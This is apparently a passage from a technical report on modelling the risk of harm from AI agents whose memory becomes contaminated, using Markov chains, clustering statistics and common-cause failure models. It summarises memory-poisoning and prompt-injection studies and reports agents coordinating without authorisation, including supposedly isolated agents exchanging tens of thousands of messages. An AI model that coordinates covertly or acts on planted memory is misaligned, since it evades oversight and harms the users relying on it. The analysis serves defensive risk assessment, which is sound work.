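The memory is already contaminated at the start in 0.99% of cases, and the chance of harm is then about 92%. Weighting the clean and contaminated starts by their probabilities gives an overall chance of 0.9901 × 8.7% + 0.0099 × 92% ≈ 9.5%, which agrees with the exact first-passage formulas for Markov chains.

The 9.5% figure applies to an agent that has long been in use, and the 8.7% figure to a new one. The difference from the independent model persists over longer periods. After 10,000 episodes, harm is practically certain under the independent model, but about 40% of agents like this one would still have caused none.

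### Why dependence makes a first harm less likely

The expected number of harms is 1,000 × 0.00099 = 0.99 in both models, because expected values add whether or not the episodes are independent. In the model with dependence, only 9.5% of runs contain any harm, so those runs average 0.99 / 0.095, or about ten harms each.

If 1,000 such agents each complete 1,000 episodes, they cause about 990 harms in total. If the episodes were independent, about 630 of the agents would cause at least one harm, but in the running example only about 95 do.

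For a single agent that has been in use for a long time, the chance of harm in the next episode starts at 0.00099. After 50 episodes without harm, it falls below 0.0001, because an agent with contaminated memory would almost certainly have caused harm by then. After a harm, the chance of another in the next episode is about 0.099, 100 times the long-run average. The independent model keeps the risk at 0.00099 in both situations, so it predicts too many first harms and too few repeats.

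This result holds for many systems besides the invented agent. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) studied random quantities that tend to rise and fall together, which they call associated if any two non-decreasing functions of them have a covariance of zero or more. When the outcomes of several trials are associated, the chance that all succeed is at least the product of their separate chances of success. So if the outcomes of episodes are associated, the chance of getting through all of them without harm is at least as high as the independent formula gives.

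They also show that a device that switches between working and failed is associated over time if its chances of staying in each state add up to at least 1. For the invented agent, with clean memory as the working state, the sum is 0.9999 + 0.99 = 1.9899. Whether a contaminated episode causes harm is also random, but these draws are independent of everything else, so the inequality still holds. With the correct average rate, the independent formula therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of a first harm.

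That limit fails if a safe episode makes later harm more likely. Suppose that exactly one of an agent's next 1,000 tasks, in a random position, contains a document that is certain to make it cause harm. Each task starts with a 0.001 probability of harm, but until the document appears, every task completed safely raises the risk of those that remain. The chance of harm over all the tasks is therefore 100%, compared with 63% if the tasks were independent.

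The limit also depends on the average rate being right. If the chance of contamination rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.0005 over 1,000 episodes as memory fills up, the chance of harm for an agent that starts clean is about 24% instead of 8.7%. With the correct average rate for those episodes, the independent formula gives more than 90%. With the old rate of 0.00099 it gives 63%, which is closer only because the low rate partly offsets the overestimate from assuming independence.

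### How large the clusters are

Statisticians measure this kind of grouping in extreme events with the extremal index, θ. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, describe θ as a number between 0 and 1 that usually equals one divided by the average cluster size. They cut a long sequence into blocks and count each block with at least one extreme event as a cluster. The average cluster size is then the expected number of extreme events in a block divided by the probability that the block contains any.

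In one of their examples, each value in a sequence is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers, so an unusually large number typically appears three times in a row and θ is 1/3. If the expected number of events over a long period is τ, the chance of none is approximately e^(−θτ), compared with e^(−τ) for independent events.

In the running example, a contamination causes ten harms on average, or an average of 10.9 if it causes any. This makes θ about 0.092, so the formula gives an 8.7% chance of harm in 1,000 episodes. The exact figure for an agent in long use is 9.5%, because the formula leaves out the chance that the 1,000 episodes begin in the middle of a contamination.

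Episodes can be correlated without their extreme events clustering. For normally distributed values whose correlation fades quickly enough as episodes get further apart, the extremal index θ equals 1, so the rarest events occur almost as if they were independent. An operator who notices that an agent has good and bad weeks therefore needs data on its most serious failures to tell whether they cluster too.

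Clusters also vary in size. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) uses the standard model, in which clusters begin at random times and each contains a random number of events. For the invented agent, the chance that another harm follows a given one before the memory clears is 0.99 × 0.917, or about 91%. About 9% of clusters therefore consist of a single harm, and 16% contain 20 or more.

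An operator with an incident log can estimate θ by dividing the number of clusters by the number of harms, an approach described in *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019). Fifty harms in five clusters would give 0.1. The operator has to choose how many consecutive harmless episodes end a cluster. The invented agent causes harm about once every ten episodes while it is contaminated, so a threshold of five would split many clusters and a threshold of 50 would split few.

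Five clusters are also very little data for estimating θ, and clustering likewise reduces the effective sample size of a test. If the hazard is also rising, there may be no single θ to estimate, because θ is hard to define for sequences whose behaviour changes over time.

### Which number matters for which decision

The table compares the running example with independent episodes at the same average rate. The figures are for 1,000 episodes of an agent that has been in use for a long time.

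| Measure | Independent episodes | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one harm | 63% | 9.5% |
| Expected number of harms | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average number of harms, if any occur | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Chance of ten or more harms | about 1 in 10 million | about 4% |
| Chance of 20 or more harms | practically zero | about 1.3% |

The chance of at least one harm matters most when the first harm does nearly all the damage. For example, once an agent has published a trade secret, publishing it again does little further damage. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of such a harm could run an agent for 51 episodes under the independent model with a rate of 0.001. In the running example, an agent that starts clean could run for 568 episodes, but this limit is reliable only if the chance of contamination stays constant.

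Expected loss is the right measure for many small costs that simply add up, such as refunds for orders the agent mishandled. Dependence between episodes does not change expected loss, as long as the cost of each harm does not depend on how many others there are.

The operator needs the last two rows when losses in quick succession are worse than the same losses spread out. A company may have enough staff to handle nine incidents in a given period but not ten. A tenth incident is almost impossible under the independent model but has a 4% chance in the running example. Insurers face the same problem when setting reserves, because they can infer little about the size of the largest claim from a correct average rate.

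Persistence lowers the chance of much rarer events much less than it lowers the chance of a first harm. Suppose one harm in 100, chosen at random, is catastrophic. The independent model gives about a 1.0% chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 episodes, and the running example gives 0.9%. A contamination usually lasts long enough for several ordinary harms but rarely for two catastrophes, so catastrophes hardly cluster. An assessor who divided the independent estimate by ten because harms come in groups of ten would badly underestimate the risk.

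This changes if the contaminated memory determines how severe the harm is. For example, a stored instruction to transfer a company's savings would make every harm in the cluster severe, so severe harms would cluster like the others.

An operator can also prevent clusters by removing all contamination immediately after each harm. For an agent that starts clean, this leaves the chance of a first harm at 8.7% but reduces the expected number of harms from 0.89 to about 0.09. Harms then occur singly, and the independent formula is nearly correct if it uses the lower rate. To reduce the chance of the first harm, the operator has to prevent contamination or find it before it causes harm.

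### Differences between agents in a fleet

Operators with many agents often track one average rate of harm for the whole fleet. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents, ten have contaminated memory that never clears, and each of these causes harm with probability 0.1 per episode. The other 990 are clean and stay clean. The average rate is 0.001 per episode, almost the same as in the running example.

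If every agent had the fleet's average harm rate, about 630 of them would cause at least one harm over 1,000 episodes. In fact only ten do, with about 100 harms each, so the operator could prevent nearly all the harm by finding and repairing them. In the running example, any agent can become contaminated, so repairing the worst agents today gives no lasting protection. An operator cannot tell these situations apart from the fleet average, but can do so from each agent's logs, which show whether the same few agents account for the harm month after month.

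A fleet's hazard can also fall without any agent becoming safer. If the operator withdraws each agent after its first harm, an average of about 3.5 of the ten contaminated agents remain in service after ten episodes each, and the fleet's hazard falls from 0.001 to about 0.00035. After 20 episodes, it is about 0.00012. If the operator had introduced a new safety instruction at the start, this fall would make the instruction look effective even if it had no effect.

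The kind of work can create similar differences. In Bouke's analysis of recent incidents, developers' figures imply that agents engaged in unauthorised coordination about 47 times as often on tasks that none of them solved as on tasks they solved. At that ratio, a fleet in which 2% of tasks are unsolvable would have about half its incidents on those tasks. An average over all tasks would be too high for ordinary work and far too low for the unsolvable tasks.

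The software around a model also affects the probability of harm. In the credential tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, GPT-5.4 leaked more often on one platform than on the other, so an average over both might not match the leak rate on either.

### Agents that share state at the same time

So far, each agent has had its own memory. When several agents share memory, files or accounts, one bad entry can affect all of them at once. Let F be the chance that a given agent causes harm over some period, and let N be the number of agents. If the agents cause harm independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − F)^N. Bouke notes that without independence, this chance can lie anywhere between F and the smaller of 1 and NF.

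If 100 agents each have a 1% risk of causing harm and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one causes harm is 63%. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the agents either all cause harm or all cause none. It is 100% if 100 tasks are assigned at random, one to each agent, and exactly one task is certain to cause harm. The expected number of harmful agents is one in every case. If the agents' outcomes are positively associated, as they often will be with a shared memory, the probability is at most 63%.

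Bouke points out that agents with the same model, environment or difficult task can fail together without exchanging anything, so a lack of communication does not make their failures independent. Agents may also communicate when their operator believes they cannot. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

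Sharing can also raise F, and a calculation that starts from the risk of an isolated agent will leave out this increase. Suppose 100 agents like the invented one share one memory and each completes one episode per round. Any of them can contaminate it, so the chance of contamination per round is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. If the memory still clears with probability 0.01 per round, it is contaminated about half the time. The rate of harm per agent per episode is then 0.05, 50 times the rate with separate memories.

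The increase depends on how the shared memory is cleared. If each of the 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of clearing it in each round, the memory is contaminated only about 1.5% of the time and the rate of harm is about 0.0015. An operator who connects agents to a shared memory therefore needs to increase checking and cleaning as more agents can write to it.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

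Engineers have long dealt with several parts of a system failing for the same reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide such a reason into a root cause and a coupling factor, which makes several parts vulnerable to that cause. For agents, a planted document could be the root cause and a shared memory the coupling factor. An operator can try to keep such documents out, or split the memory so that one document reaches fewer agents.

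The most common model is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone, and the second covers failures from a shared cause. The factor β is therefore the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every component in the group fail.

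If β is 0.1 for the 100 agents with a 1% risk each, each agent has an independent risk of about 0.9%, and there is a 0.1% chance of an event that makes all 100 cause harm. The chance of at least one harm falls slightly, from 63% to about 60%, while the chance that all 100 cause harm rises from practically zero to 0.1%.

The effect is more serious when one agent checks another. Suppose a second agent reviews the first agent's actions, each fails 1% of the time, and harm occurs only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 11 in 10,000. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind would reduce it only to about 10 in 10,000, because the shared cause makes all three agents fail.

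In *STK3405*, a reliability course at the University of Oslo, Huseby and Dahl give the general rule for what happens when associated components are wrongly assumed to be independent. The assumption underestimates reliability if the system needs every component to work, and overestimates it if the system needs only one. A run of episodes without harm is the first kind of system and an agent with a reviewer is the second, so a single correction for dependence cannot work for both.

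To use the model, an assessor must decide which agents to group together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Sharing a memory, model, set of instructions or login would be a reason to group agents. A reviewer that reads the same contaminated memory as the agent it reviews belongs in that agent's group, even if it runs on a different model.

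The assessor also needs a value for β, which engineers estimate from failure data, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out a safety action. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain its scores. There is no good reason to expect the same range for AI agents, which may share an entire memory. Until operators have data on joint failures, they can calculate the risk for several values of β and see whether their decision changes.

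Even with a good value for β, the assumption that every agent fails together is often too strong. In the running example, a contaminated shared memory would cause only about ten of 100 agents to do harm per round. The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, fits this case better because each component has its own chance of failing when a shared shock occurs. With a chance of 0.1 for each agent, at least one of the 100 is almost certain to cause harm in the first contaminated round. A single contaminated agent would take about ten episodes on average to cause harm, which would give its operator more time to find the contamination.

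## Markov chains that include the state of memory

An assessor can drop the assumption of a constant hazard by letting the risk of each episode depend on the state of the agent's memory when the episode starts. If that state captures everything about past episodes that affects future risk, the sequence of episodes is a Markov chain, and simple algebra gives the average time to the first harm. Software engineers have long used a simpler chain, in which the risk depends only on whether the previous run failed.

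### Chains based on the last outcome

Chen and Mills (1996), in *A binary Markov process model for random testing*, proposed a two-state Markov chain to replace the binomial distribution, the usual model for the number of failures in a series of independent test runs. In the chain, a run fails with probability a after a success and probability b after a failure. If a and b are equal, the runs are independent. If b is larger, failures cluster. In the long run, the share of runs that fail is a / (a + 1 − b). Chen and Mills derived the probability of any given number of failures during testing, and showed that one cannot, in general, ignore correlation between runs when estimating reliability.

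Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2009), in *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent*, looked for such correlation in real programs. They ran existing test suites and recorded the sequence of passes and failures. To test for independence, they counted how often each outcome followed a pass and how often it followed a failure, and compared the counts with those expected if the previous outcome made no difference. If they rejected independence, they counted sequences of three to test whether the next outcome depended only on the last one, and then counted longer sequences. In a chain of order three, the next outcome depends on the last three.

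| Program | Tests | Failures | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indent, which formats C code | 152 | 27 | Depends on the last outcome |
| The preprocessor of the GCC compiler | 2,424 | 158 | Depends on the last three outcomes |
| Space, an aerospace program, with one fault | 13,555 | 709 | Independent |
| Space with five faults | 13,555 | 2,369 | No chain up to order three fits |

Indent failed 41% of the time after a failure and 13% of the time after a success. The Markov chain gave nearly the same overall failure rate as the independence model (18.0% compared with 17.8%), but a very different forecast for the next run. The GCC preprocessor failed about 4% of the time after three successes and 68% after three failures. The order of its chain is less certain, because many of the longer sequences were too rare to test reliably.

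None of these programs kept anything from one run to the next. When Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill ran the tests in 30 random orders, every test gave the same result as before, and successive results looked independent. The failures had clustered because developers had put similar tests next to each other. In the version of Space with five faults, long series of consecutive failures came from 3,555 tests that other researchers had added to exercise particular parts of the code.

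Failures could cluster in an agent's log because the agent carries state from one task to the next, or because similar tasks came in a row. Reordering the tasks helps to separate these causes, since an agent that carries state may do the same task differently in a different position. An agent's results also vary at random, so an assessor would have to run each order several times.

### Harmless episodes can hide contamination

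A chain based on outcomes treats all harmless episodes alike, but a contaminated agent often causes no harm. In the running example, nine out of ten contaminated episodes are harmless and look the same in the log as clean ones.

Suppose an operator has enough data from the running example to estimate the last-outcome chain exactly. The probability of harm is 0.099 after a harmful episode and 0.00089 after a harmless one. The chain therefore forecasts repeated harm well. But after a harmless episode, it predicts a first harm in 1 / 0.00089, or about 1,120 episodes on average, while the correct figure for a clean agent is about 10,900. The first harm of every contamination follows a harmless episode, so the operator can never foresee it from the last outcome.

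Basing the chain on more past outcomes improves its predictions slowly. After three harmless episodes in a row, the hazard is 0.00073, so a third-order chain predicts a first harm in about 1,370 episodes. The hazard gets close to that of a clean agent only after almost 50 harmless episodes in a row, and a chain based on 50 outcomes would have 2^50 states. A chain that includes the memory needs only two states before the first harm.

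*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) shows how the memory of an agent that works in the background can become contaminated without any harmful outcome. In one experiment, misleading content was already in the agent's short-term context when the user asked it to save the session, as users occasionally do. The saved content then influenced the agent's answers in a fresh session. Without web search, the attack's average success rate ranged from 17.8% to 75.6% across four levels of prompting to save. An outcome log would probably record the session with the save as an ordinary success.

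### A chain with clean, contaminated and harmed states

In the running example, the state must include whether memory is clean or contaminated. A third state, harmed, marks the first harm. The table gives the probability of each state after one episode.

| State before the episode | Clean after it | Contaminated after it | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Contaminated | 0.009 | 0.891 | 0.1 |
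| Harmed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in the previous section, 0.009 is the chance that a contaminated agent causes no harm and its memory then clears, which leaves a 0.891 chance that it causes no harm and stays contaminated. The harmed state is absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves it. A real agent may well continue after a harm, but the chain can stop there because it is used to find the time until the first harm, called a first-passage time.

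Let C be the average number of episodes up to and including the first harm for an agent that starts clean, and let X be the same average for one that starts contaminated. Each agent completes one episode and then faces the average wait from wherever it has ended up:

C = 1 + 0.9999 C + 0.0001 X

X = 1 + 0.009 C + 0.891 X

The first equation simplifies to C = 10,000 + X, because a clean agent takes 10,000 episodes on average to become contaminated. Substituting this into the second gives 0.1 X = 91, so X = 910 and C = 10,910. Under the independent-episode model with the same long-run rate, the average is 1 / 0.00099, or about 1,010.

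The average interval between one harm and the next is still 1,010. Most intervals are short because they fall within a single contamination, and a few are very long. An operator who uses this average to predict the first harm from a clean start will underestimate the wait by a factor of more than ten.

A contaminated agent first causes harm after 910 episodes on average, but few agents do so near episode 910. In 92% of cases, harm comes before the memory clears, after about nine episodes on average. In the other 8%, the memory clears first, and harm comes an average of 10,910 episodes later. An operator who has just found contamination should therefore plan for harm after about nine episodes.

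For chains with more states, it is easier to do the same calculation with matrices. Let Q contain the transition probabilities among the states that are not absorbing, here the four numbers for clean and contaminated memory. The fundamental matrix is

N = (I − Q)^(−1),

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the expected number of episodes that the agent spends in one state before absorption, given its starting state. In the running example:

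| Starting state | Clean episodes before absorption | Contaminated episodes before absorption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10,900 | 10 | 10,910 |
| Contaminated | 900 | 10 | 910 |

The ten contaminated episodes include the one that causes harm. The number is the same for both starting states because each contaminated episode has a one in ten chance of causing harm.

The equations also give a general formula. If q is the probability of contamination, b the probability that a contaminated episode causes harm, and r the probability that it causes no harm and the memory then clears, the average time to first harm from a clean start is

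C = 1/q + 1/b + r/(q × b).

The operator can use it to compare safeguards:

| Change to the running example | Average episodes to first harm from a clean start |
|---|---|
| None | 10,910 |
| Contamination half as likely | 21,810 |
| Harm half as likely in a contaminated episode | 11,920 |
| Clearing ten times as likely | 19,010 |
| No clearing at all | 10,010 |

Halving the chance that memory becomes contaminated delays the first harm more than making contaminated memory ten times as likely to clear, because contaminated memory usually causes harm before it clears. Halving the chance of harm in each contaminated episode barely helps, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the planted document.

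*Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026), which concerns systems that process documents, uses a model in which contaminated memory is never cleared. It gives the probability that memory is still clean after k steps as (1 − p_e × p_c)^k, where p_e × p_c corresponds to q. The formula has the same form as the one for independent episodes, but it applies to contamination instead of harm. The chain for the running example also keeps some independence, because the chance of contamination is the same in every clean episode. It would therefore be wrong for an agent that an attacker targets repeatedly for a week and then leaves alone.

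### Chains estimated from the steps of an episode

The running example takes the states and probabilities as given. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that derives both from traces, the records of what agents did at each step. It models a single task as a chain with two absorbing states, success and failure.

The method first turns each step into a list of numbers that encode features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. The method sets the number of groups according to how well separated they are. It then counts how often each state leads directly to each of the others, to success, and to failure.

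The transition probabilities come from these counts after a small adjustment, Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary transition of every possible kind. If the agent left state i a total of c_i times, went to state j on c_ij of them, and has m states besides success and failure, the estimate is

(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2).

The adjustment keeps an unobserved transition from getting a probability of zero, but it would be a poor choice when contamination is rare. If an operator observed 1,000 clean episodes and no contamination, the formula with m = 2 would put the chance of contamination at about 0.001, almost entirely because of the imaginary transition. That estimate is ten times the value in the running example.

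Once it has the transition probabilities, TraceToChain uses the fundamental matrix, which it credits to Kemeny and Snell, to calculate the chance of success eventually and within any given number of steps. It can also estimate how a local change, such as a fallback tool, would affect overall reliability without rerunning the benchmark.

The method accepts a chain only if it passes two checks. The first compares a first-order chain with a second-order chain, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, to see whether the next step depends on the previous step as well as the current one. The second compares the predicted distribution of times to success with the observed one. In a test on 15 sets of artificial traces in which the previous step did matter, the second check accepted the incorrect first-order chain every time, while the first check always rejected it. A chain can therefore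 predict when tasks finish and still misrepresent how one step leads to another.

For the main test, the researchers generated 400 traces for each of seven agent frameworks. For each framework, they fitted a chain to half of the traces and used it to predict the other half. The predicted and observed probabilities of success by any given step, up to the fiftieth, differed by at most 0.053. The median of the frameworks' largest differences was 0.048. All seven chains passed the checks.

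These results show that the method can recover a Markov chain from noisy data when the data came from one. The traces were artificial and generated by an absorbing chain, so the test could not show whether real agents behave like one. The researchers left real traces from τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, to future work because they lacked the necessary data on individual steps.

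TraceToChain also assumes that episodes are independent. Every trace begins in the same initial state and ends in success or failure, and the formulas for repeated trials assume independence. The paper does allow for trials that share a hidden condition, and recommends using, as a warning sign, the gap between the observed and predicted chance that all the trials succeed. For the GPT-4o results in the first section, the gap is 23 percentage points.

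In that analysis, the hidden condition stays the same for all the trials, so it cannot represent a memory that becomes contaminated between trials. The step labels would not show this change either, because a tool call looks the same whether or not a false memory prompted it. To use the method for an agent with memory, an assessor would have to include the memory state in the description of each step and start each trace with the memory state left by the previous one.

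### Error and recovery within one run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain much closer to the running example. An agent's run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated one recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, the chance of getting through 100 steps without failure is about 0.1 if the agent never recovers and about 0.6 if r = 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

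Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on recovery, but in the running example preventing contamination matters more. The difference comes from the chance that a contamination ends in failure, which is b / (b + r), the ratio used in the previous section. With r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, this chance is one in six, so recovery prevents most failures. In the running example the chance is 92%, and clearing would have to be much faster to have a similar effect.

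Empirical work by Wang and colleagues suggests that real recovery can be slow. They used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The agents or their tools responded to a problem in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the error from the agent's state. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the chain has returned to the clean state. Because the sample leaves out runs in which recovery saved the task, it cannot be used to estimate r. Wang and colleagues also don't report that a human checked the annotations.

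The chain models a single run that starts in the clean state. With q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, a 20-step task fails about 7.5% of the time from a clean start and about 22% from a contaminated one. About 8.5% of tasks that start clean end contaminated without failing. These count as survivals, which is reasonable if the agent then forgets everything. If it keeps its state, the next task starts contaminated and is nearly three times as likely to fail as one that starts clean.

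To extend the chain across episodes, each episode would have to start in the state that the last one left, as updated by a handover step. For a false belief in the context, this step needs the probabilities, described earlier, that the belief is written to memory, retained and retrieved. It also has to allow for anything that happens between episodes, such as a permission expiring or another agent changing a shared file.

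An agent that fails at one task usually gets another, and its memory may be clean or contaminated when it starts the next one. A chain that counts harms after the first therefore cannot treat failure as an absorbing state, and the assessor needs to specify the state of the agent's memory after each harm. The failed state can remain absorbing if the assessor wants only the time to the first harm.

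If every contaminated ending in the 20-step example carried over, about 8.8% of the agents that survived the first episode would fail in the second. This is only slightly above the original 7.5% because most of these agents are still clean. Comparing average failure rates in successive episodes could easily miss the effect, even though the risk has nearly tripled for the agents that carried an error forward.

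### Finding the probabilities

The chance of harm in each memory state is the easiest part of the chain to measure, because an experimenter can set the state directly. *StateWise* (2026) does this for 150 cases, running agents with a correct memory record, a corrupted version of it, or no record. The correct and corrupted conditions differ only in that record. One of the paper's two main scores was 80.7% with the correct record, 45.3% with no record, and only modestly lower than that with the corrupted record. Removing the record reduced harm but also deprived the agent of information it needed for the task.

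Deleting a bad record may leave memory different from what it was before contamination. If the risk model counts failed tasks as harms, or if the deleted record also contained a safety restriction, the chain needs a separate state for missing information.

The chances of contamination and clearing are harder to measure because they depend on what happens in ordinary use. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models sessions that pass harmful behaviour to one another like an infection. It compares harm with and without an inherited state, but treats harm in normal sessions only as a proxy for the rate at which clean sessions turn harmful by themselves. It also warns against using the share of harmless outcomes as a recovery rate, because that share includes refusals, failed attempts and timeouts. To measure the two chances, an operator would have to inspect stored state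 after many ordinary episodes. At the contamination rate in the running example, observing ten contaminations would take about 100,000 clean episodes.

Even with enough data, one constant probability of clearing may not fit. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies errors in a memory that an agent writes for itself, with no attacker. If the agent keeps replacing old entries, the share of wrong ones can settle at a stable long-run level, as in the running example. In the memory stores the paper examined, the share instead ended at one extreme or the other, and the first few steps determined which. One safeguard admitted a new entry only if it agreed with the majority of those already stored, so once most entries were false, it accepted the falsehood and rejected the correction.

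If the chance of clearing a memory store depends on how many of its entries are already wrong, the state has to include the share of wrong entries, or at least a separate condition from which the memory does not recover. In the running example, removing all clearing reduces the average time to first harm only from 10,910 episodes to 10,010. But the expected number of harms in the first 10,000 episodes rises from about ten to about 370, because an agent that becomes contaminated stays contaminated.

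## Hidden-state models for when contamination cannot be observed

The chain in the previous section moves between clean and contaminated memory, but an operator usually cannot see which state an agent is in. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives the example of an imported note with an instruction to use "Harbor Clearing" in future expense summaries. The agent keeps this as a default rule after the note is gone, but otherwise completes its tasks normally. Tools can also hide contamination. In an example from *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), an agent calls a shared tool and gets dates in an unexpected format because of a change left over from earlier use. Its analysis goes wrong, but the log shows only a successful call.

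A hidden Markov model keeps the Markov chain, but its state has to be inferred from outcomes. It is a type of state-space model, in which a hidden state changes over time and outcomes depend on it. The modeller specifies how likely the state is to change between episodes and how likely each outcome is in each state.

### Updating the probability of contamination

The calculation that turns a record of outcomes into a probability for each state is called filtering. In the running example, let b be the probability that memory is contaminated when an episode starts. A contaminated episode is harmless with probability 0.9 and a clean one is always harmless, so after a harmless episode Bayes' rule gives

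b′ = 0.9b / (1 − 0.1b).

The memory may then clear or become contaminated before the next episode, which starts with

b_next = 0.99b′ + 0.0001(1 − b′).

For an agent that has been in use for a long time, b is 0.99%. One harmless episode lowers it to 0.89%. One harmful episode raises b′ to 100%, and the next episode starts with b at 99%.

After ten harmless episodes in a row, b is 0.38%, and after 50 it is 0.095%. It then levels off at about 0.092%, because every episode brings a new 0.01% chance of contamination and earlier outcomes are no evidence about a record the agent has just written. About half of this 0.092% comes from the chance that contamination occurred in the last six episodes, and 90% from the last 20.

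Suppose the operator learns that the agent has just read a suspicious document and estimates a 20% chance that the document contaminated the memory. After ten harmless episodes, the chance of contamination is still about 7%, and it takes 29 to bring it below 1%. The document has an 18% chance of causing harm within the first 29 episodes, so waiting to see whether harm occurs is a poor safeguard.

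The type of task also affects how much evidence a harmless episode provides against contamination. In the earlier figures for GPT-5.4 with planted memories about actions, the chance of harm was 81% in a related task and about 2% in an unrelated one. A harmless related task therefore multiplies the odds of contamination by 0.19, and a harmless unrelated one by 0.98. About 80 harmless unrelated tasks provide as much evidence as one harmless related task, so a filter that doesn't account for the type of task can make a contaminated agent look safe.

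### A hidden-state model fitted to Claude and GPT

In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) applied a hidden Markov model to long conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They built the conversations from four benchmarks in two domains. The reasoning domain combined BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, with RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test. The coding domain combined DS-1000, a set of data science problems, with MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

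Each model worked through a domain in one conversation, with earlier questions and answers still in its context, and began a new conversation only when the domain changed. The researchers scored each task as a success or failure by comparing the answer with the correct one or by running the code. Their data therefore concern wrong answers in a growing conversation, not harm from stored memory.

Each domain in the model has its own hidden state. The chance of success depends on the current state and on which benchmark the task comes from, and the probabilities of moving between states stay constant. The success rates in a domain share a common prior distribution, so the estimate for a combination of state and benchmark with few observations also uses data from the other combinations. The comparison model, from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large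 Language Models* (2025), has the same hierarchy of domains and benchmarks but treats outcomes as independent.

To find the probability of n successes in a row, let θ_s be the average success rate in state s for the expected mix of tasks, and let A(s, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′. Then

R_s(1) = θ_s

R_s(n) = θ_s × Σ A(s, s′) R_s′(n − 1),

where the sum runs over all states s′. The agent has to succeed at the current task, move to some state, and succeed at the remaining n − 1 tasks from there. The last step is to average R_s(n) over the states in which the sequence might begin. With success rates of 1 for clean memory and 0.9 for contaminated memory, the same recursion gives the running example's 8.7% chance of harm in 1,000 episodes from a clean start.

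For Claude's reasoning conversation, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues used three states:

| Current state | Success rate | Next state is 1 | Next state is 2 | Next state is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.9778 | 0.0180 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.0120 | 0.9385 | 0.0495 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.0300 | 0.0179 | 0.9521 |

These states last 45, 16 and 21 tasks on average. The recursion gives an 89% chance of two successes in a row from state 1, but only 3% from state 2. Averaged across reasoning and coding, the estimated chance that 20 tasks all succeed is 13.0% for Claude and 14.6% for GPT-5.2.

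### Whether ignoring dependence causes overconfidence

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that models with independent outcomes may understate uncertainty. Their main evidence is the width of the 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true reliability with 95% probability if the model is right. For Claude's reasoning tasks, this interval is 0.218 wide under the hidden-state model and much narrower under the independent one. But an interval can also be wide because the model has more parameters than the data can determine.

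Their comparison of the models' predictions gives little evidence of hidden states. They fitted each model to the first 70% of a conversation and scored its predictions for the rest. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcomes, so less negative is better.

| Conversation | One state | Three states | Gain from three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.43 | −72.22 | 0.21 |
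| Claude, coding | −21.54 | −23.05 | −1.51 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.20 | −70.38 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.63 | −25.36 | 0.27 |

A gain of 0.21 means that the three-state model gave Claude's reasoning results a probability only 24% higher than the single-state model did. The two-state model achieved nearly all of that gain. For Claude's coding results, the single-state model gave a probability 4.5 times as high as the three-state model did. The single-state model treats outcomes as independent given the benchmark, so the largest difference in the table favours independence.

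Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues put Claude's recorded reasoning results in random order, which removes any effect of one task on the next, and refitted the three-state model. If dependence had caused the interval's width, shuffling should also have narrowed it. The interval instead widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. Shuffling in blocks, which preserves some of the original order, narrowed it to 0.205. The average reliability stayed at about 0.89 throughout.

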